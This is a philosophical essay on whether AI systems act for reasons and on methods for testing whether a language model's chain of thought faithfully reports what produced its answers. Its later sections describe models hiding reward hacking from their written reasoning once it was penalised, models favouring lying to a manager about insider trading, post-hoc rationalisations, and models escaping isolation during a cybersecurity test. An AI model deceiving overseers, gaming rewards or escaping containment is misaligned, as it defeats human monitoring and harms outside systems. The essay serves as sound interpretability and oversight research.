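Davidson's standard for a pro attitude is low, since even an urge to drink paint meets it. The objection must therefore be that the loan system has nothing even as simple as an urge, not just that it makes no considered judgement of value. That seems right, since the system computes a score for each application and does nothing further to bring about any result.

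Interpretive theories hold that a reason explanation shows what was good about a decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Graff argues that anyone who gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker took one thing to count in favour of another. This requirement assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A loan officer who refuses people from one postcode may say that she expects them to default and wants to protect the bank. An analyst answering on behalf of lending software can describe its training data or the lender's aims, but neither is a concern of the software's.

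Baum and colleagues could reply that they said they were speaking loosely, which would make part of the dispute about words. Graff's practical warning would still stand. Talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much. If Herbert hears that the system's reason for passing over April is that people like her soon leave, he may assume it has taken into account, as a colleague would, that she just bought a house nearby. A system with no input for that information cannot have done so. Graff recommends treating the outputs of these methods as causal explanations instead, which is the better choice for classifiers.

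### Davidson on thinking machines

Davidson combined the two approaches that Graff treats separately. He held that reasons are causes and that people can identify someone's beliefs and desires only by interpreting that person as largely consistent and reasonable. He applied both ideas to computers in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation".

Davidson saw no objection in principle to a thinking artefact. If a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he wrote, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. But he thought that a computer would need a great many beliefs and desires to have even one. A computer may supply the departure time of a Tuesday flight from Turin to London without knowing when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of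 the week. A chess computer does not want to win unless it has a general idea of winning and other desires that can compete with the desire to win. The loan system falls far short of these requirements, which gives Graff's conclusion about classifiers independent support.

Davidson also required a history of causal contact with the world. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that the interrogator cannot tell from the messages what the machine means by its words, if it means anything, because a programmer who understands English may have supplied all the connections between words and things. To find out, the interrogator would have to watch the machine respond to objects and events that both of them can observe.

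Even that might not be enough, because Davidson held that "thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort", though he admitted that it is unclear exactly what sort. He imagined someone who says "That's a dog" on seeing a dog, but who learned the word from "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. That person's word applies to cogs. A computer that has no past experience of dogs, but whose sensors make it print "That's a dog" whenever one is in range, cannot mean *dog* by the word either, and there is no reason to think that it means anything.

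A program specifies how a device turns some symbols into others, but not what the symbols are about, so reading it would not settle whether the device has reasons of its own. Davidson concluded that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs and desires is to try to interpret its behaviour as one would a person's. A researcher could therefore have a complete causal account of a system's output and still not know whether the system had a reason for it.

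### Whether language-model agents are different

Language models are a harder case than classifiers, especially when they run as agents that carry out tasks. A language model can explain what a flight is, where Turin is and which day follows Tuesday, so Davidson's complaint about the flight computer does not apply to it in the same way. It is more doubtful that a model has the right history of contact with the things it describes. Much of its output about dogs comes from the writing of people who have met dogs, and Davidson doubted that knowledge somewhere in a computer's past was enough. But he allowed that a thought can trace back to its object indirectly, as most people's thoughts about squid presumably do.

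An agent also interacts directly with some things. It may edit a file, receive an error message and edit the file again, while an observer watches the same file. This resembles the three-way relation between machine, interpreter and shared world that Davidson wanted the interrogator to see. By his standard, the case for an agent having thoughts about files is stronger than the case for it having thoughts about dogs. But he also thought that a thinking artefact would have to resemble a person physically in important ways, which language models do not. His reason was that people must be able to interpret the artefact, and how much of a body this requires is an open question.

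Graff's objection to causal theories is also less secure here. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends explaining AI systems with generalised versions of belief and desire. It grants that the systems may lack the human versions, but holds that they have goals and representations in some sense, as even thermostats do. The comparison with thermostats weakens this as a reply to Graff, because a thermostat does not treat the cold as a reason to turn on the heating. An agent's goal may support a stronger reply if it leads to different actions in different circumstances and competes with other goals.

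*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out a condition for such a state to have causal control. A mental state is a "difference-making" cause of an action if the action varies with whether the state is present while other things stay fixed. Suppose an agent has the goal of finding the cheapest flight. If it would not have booked the 6 a.m. flight without that goal, and would book it in similar circumstances with the goal, then the goal, or its machine counterpart, made the difference. The agent would then have something with the causal role of a pro attitude. Baum and colleagues disagree with Graff about whether that is enough for favouring.

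*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the bolder claim that current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons. It argues that a model could not handle demanding conversations without tracking its users' reasons, and that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons should be able to respond to its own. The second step needs more support, because a detective can work out why a murderer killed without having any reason to kill.

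The interpretive objection needs more revision. If someone asks the agent why it booked the 6 a.m. flight, it may reply that the flight was the cheapest and the user wanted to save money. This is a recognisable concern. It came from the user, but human travel agents also act on their clients' concerns. However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and a language model can give an equally sensible answer for a choice it made in some other way.

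### Giving and asking for reasons

Some philosophers judge whether a system has reasons by its role in a social practice instead of by its internal states. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a claim lies in what supports it and what follows from it. Marchettoni argues that whether an AI system is a rational agent depends on whether it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the complexity of its neural network does not disqualify it.

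Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, also start from Brandom but reach a different conclusion. They argue that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons in discourse. If we cannot hold machines responsible for what they do, we cannot hold them to account for the worth of what they say either. Graff's dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), makes a related argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life". According to Utrecht University's summary, *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. This argument is about moral reasons, so it would not by itself rule out an agent having a reason to book a cheap flight.

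According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves as people do. But a language model has something like this self-regulation within a conversation, because a reason it has written stays in the text from which it produces its next words and can influence them. This influence normally ends with the conversation, whereas a loan officer's colleagues can remind her a month later of the reasons she gave.

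Even if an AI system took full part in the practice of giving and defending reasons, a particular reason it stated could still be false. The corrupt minister can give reasons for her tax and answer objections to it, and voters can hold her responsible for it, even though her stated reason, reducing child obesity, is not why she introduced it.

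## Testing whether a stated reason produced the output

Researchers can rerun a language model with a cited consideration removed and check whether its answer changes. Nobody can rerun the corrupt minister's tax decision with her husband's company left out. Researchers also don't need to settle whether the model has reasons of its own before running the test. On the functional view, information that helps determine an output is a reason for it, but someone who rejects that view can still ask whether the consideration cited in an explanation affected the answer.

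An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. A chain of thought can help produce the answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation given afterwards in reply to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning. If the prompt also influences the answer directly, the chain of thought is unfaithful, and it can look plausible without representing the computation behind the answer.

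### A procedure in four steps

1. Change the suspected cause, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and see whether the answer changes.
2. Check whether the explanation mentions that cause.
3. Change the stated reasoning and see whether the answer follows.
4. Where possible, look inside the model for the computation that the explanation describes.

Suppose a lender's language model refuses an application and gives low income as the reason. A tester first changes the postcode. If the model now approves the application, the postcode affected the decision and the explanation left it out. She then restores the postcode and edits the model's reasoning to say that the income is adequate. If the model still refuses, the stated reason probably didn't affect the decision. This second test works only on a chain of thought written before the answer, because text written after an answer can't have produced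 it.

Each step takes many runs. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

### Planting a hint

Researchers often add the suspected cause to the prompt themselves. Suppose they ask a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and record its answers. They then ask again, adding to each question a remark that a professor favours an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to that option on 300 questions, and 90 (30%) of its explanations for those answers mention the remark.

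Some of those answers might have moved anyway. The researchers therefore ask all the questions once more without the hint, and 40 answers move to the option that the hint would have favoured. The hint then accounts for about 260 of the 300 moves. The corrected rate is highest, at 90/260 or about 35%, if all 90 mentions belong to those 260. It falls to 50/260, or about 19%, if 40 of the mentions belong to answers that would have moved anyway.

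Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known study of this kind. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. Barez and colleagues also report a separate test by Chua and Evans, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's specialised training in reasoning, only 7%. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ widely because the rate depends on the hints and on how researchers count mentions. These models are nearly two years old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

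Researchers still use a stricter form of the test. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to make reasoning more faithful, plants hints that suggest wrong answers to questions the model gets right without them. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the change is hard to attribute to its own mistakes. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer, which would bring the 40 chance moves in the constructed example close to zero. A second model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Mentioning the hint is not enough, because a model could mention the professor's opinion, say it will ignore it, and adopt it anyway.

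### Changing the written reasoning

A hint test can show that an explanation left out a cause, but not whether the reasoning it gave had any effect on the output. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced the early tests for such an effect, which cut the reasoning short or removed steps from it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, went further by moving reasoning from one decision to another. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid drawn in text, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers paired the description of one situation with reasoning from another in which the agent had made a different move. They cut this reasoning off about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through and made the model choose a move immediately.

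Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on the cut. It gave the move it had made in the situation described 13% to 17%. The written reasoning influenced the model's choice more than the grid did.

However, much of the later reasoning in an ordinary run may justify a move already chosen rather than help to produce it. Okcu and colleagues also stopped the agent at many points in its own reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the agent stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had settled first, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

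In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the better of two actions in simulated household tasks, rewarding it for the right choice and not for the content of its reasoning. They then tested it on 400 new pairs, with and without reasoning. It chose correctly 86.5% of the time when it could reason first and 80.75% when it had to answer directly, a net loss of 23 correct choices. The reasoning made some difference, but the model usually chose correctly without it.

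They also inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, which the model followed in 81.75% of cases before the training and 28.25% afterwards. This means the trained model is better at resisting bad advice, but also that its answers depend on something besides the text in front of it. Its answers are therefore harder to explain than those of a model that always followed its written reasoning.

### When reasoning works by the wrong route

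Even if changing the stated reasoning changes the answer, the argument it contains may not be what caused the change. Text that repeatedly mentions option C may make "C" a more likely next word, regardless of how well it argues for C. The stated reasoning would then cause the answer through a deviant causal chain, much as the climber's wish to be rid of the weight loosens his grip without his choosing to let go.

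Okcu and colleagues found that a bare assertion can be very effective at changing an agent's choice of move. They interrupted the agent's reasoning and added one sentence stating that its second choice was correct. When the agent gave the move it was going to make a probability below 70%, the added sentence always switched its preference to the suggested move. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the sentence did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The added sentence gave no reason for the move, unless the agent treated it as testimony.

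A tester can try to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of naming its conclusion. One altered version of the text would keep the argument but never name the option it supports. Another would replace the argument with irrelevant sentences but name the option as often as the original does. If the second version changes as many answers as the first, the argument is probably not what changes them.

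The grid experiment offers some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. The probability of the eventual move rose from 35% early in the reasoning to 92% late in it, and it rose in nearly the same way at points where the text had not yet named a chosen move. Repetition therefore can't account for the whole increase. But the preference could have formed inside the network while the text reflected it without causing it, which is why the fourth step matters.

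### Looking inside the model

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues describe the 2025 finding, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, in which a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a result in a certain range. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

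This explanation is a clear case of after-the-fact justification. The school method is valid and gives 95, and anyone could use it to check the answer, but the model didn't use it to do the sum. A hint test would not have exposed the mismatch, because it checks whether an explanation leaves out a planted cause, and nobody had planted one here.

Internal evidence can mislead too. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the agent was from a stretch of internal activity, but editing that activity gave them little control over what the agent did. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push of the same size.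 Replacing the whole stretch with activity from another decision redirected the agent in 20.8% of cases. They rightly don't conclude that the model didn't use the information, since a different edit might have worked.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation by itself. They count the reasoning as faithful only if it is sound, affects the answer and discloses all the relevant causes. They think the design of language models makes the third condition hard to meet, because a network follows many routes to an answer at once and a single series of steps can describe at most one of them. They also found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

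Davidson's causal condition is less demanding because it requires a stated reason to be a cause, but not the only cause. An explanation can therefore leave out other causes and still be right about the one it gives. The trigonometry derivation fails even this weaker standard because its steps had little influence on the answer, which came from the hint.

There is also evidence that chains of thought are often informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, so its account of the method can be wrong without affecting the answer. But if a problem is too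 long for the model to solve without writing out intermediate results, those results have to affect the answer.

Barez and colleagues object only to relying on chains of thought without further checks, not to using them, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They also discuss the view that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. For example, a model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases but support it with textbook medicine that a doctor can verify. That explanation can help justify the diagnosis, but a hospital investigating why the model misses the disease in certain patients would need to know about the copying.

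### Penalising what a model writes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

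During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scorer, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change.

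Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. The result comes from one small run, but Barez and colleagues describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning also learned to hide what they were doing.

### Two causes that hide each other

The first and third steps assume that removing a cause will change the answer. That assumption fails when another cause would produce the same answer on its own. Suppose a model's own calculation leads to option C, and a hint also suggests C. The model would answer B only if both were removed.

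| | Calculation intact | Calculation corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Hint present | C | C |
| Hint removed | C | B |

If a tester removes only the hint, the answer is still C, and the same is true if they corrupt only the calculation. From these two tests, they would conclude that neither mattered. Changing both shows that at least one did, but not which of them produced C in the original run. The example of the avocado shopper, who would have gone out for yogurt if the discount had been cancelled, raises the same difficulty for non-causal theories of reasons.

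Barez and colleagues run into this problem with one of their own examples. A model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. When someone deletes that step, the model still answers 12. They conclude that the model was not relying on the step, but they attribute the result to redundant routes in the network, where one route can take over when another is blocked. If that is right, the test shows that the step was unnecessary, but the step may still have produced the answer the first time, with a memorised fact producing it only after the deletion.

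Hints that contradict the model's own answer, like those in *CRoS*, avoid the problem because the hint and the calculation then favour different answers. Outside the laboratory, a tester can't choose the causes this way. For example, a lender's model may refuse an applicant whose income and postcode would each have been enough to cause a refusal.

### Reports of an earlier choice

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to illustrate a different mistake. The prompt tells a model to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and to reply only that it is done. Later, the user asks which option it chose. The mistake, a natural one, is to take the answer as a report of the earlier choice.

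In this game there was no earlier choice to report. The text a language model has processed so far determines its internal state, and that text was identical in every run, so the model can't have settled on option 7 in one run and option 3 in another. When asked for their choice, the two models tested, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, gave answers spread across the ten options. But when the prompt stated in advance that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could retain a choice when there was one.

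The models could also explain a choice once it had entered the text, even though nothing had made them choose it beforehand. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason for it, they gave that reason. A later explanation can therefore be accurate, but a tester can't tell from its wording whether the stated reason produced the choice or was made up afterwards. Claude's account of its addition was open to the same doubt, because Claude was asked for it after doing the sum.

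Random selection can also produce an answer that the model rates as less likely. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the selection method allowed the false answer, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false. In some of these cases, the model had given the true answer a higher probability, so it would be a mistake to ask why it preferred the false one.

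### A model's own objective or a supplied one

Shkolnikov used similar methods to test for a motive to deceive. In a simulated firm, a trading agent has bought shares on an inside tip, and a manager asks whether it had the information before the trade. The models leaned more towards denying it when the manager did not already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even with no money at stake. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. Still, the models favoured denial more when it could mislead the manager, which is stronger evidence of a deceptive mechanism than a false answer alone.

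The agent's stated objective was a worse explanation of the concealment. Telling the models to maximise quarterly returns made them conceal more, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. This comparison was exploratory, and the models did not reliably register the financial stakes. If the result holds up, "it lied to protect its profits" would be the wrong explanation, even though it fits the story.

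Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and compares this with Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an action and one that causes it. He argues that no experiment he knows of establishes such agency from deceptive behaviour, because the prompt may have supplied the objective, the model may have learned it in training, or the surrounding software may have kept the model at the task. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems. The prompt had set the objective, and the software kept calling on the models to continue, so the incident is strong evidence of what they could do but not of any goal of their own.

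Davidson's causal condition requires a pro attitude to cause the action, but it does not require the agent to have originated the attitude. People get many of their desires from parents, employers and advertisements, and still act on them. An objective supplied by a prompt could therefore function as a pro attitude if it guided the model's behaviour in the right way. The objective's source still matters in practice, because an operator can delete an objective from a prompt, but removing one learned in training may require retraining the model.
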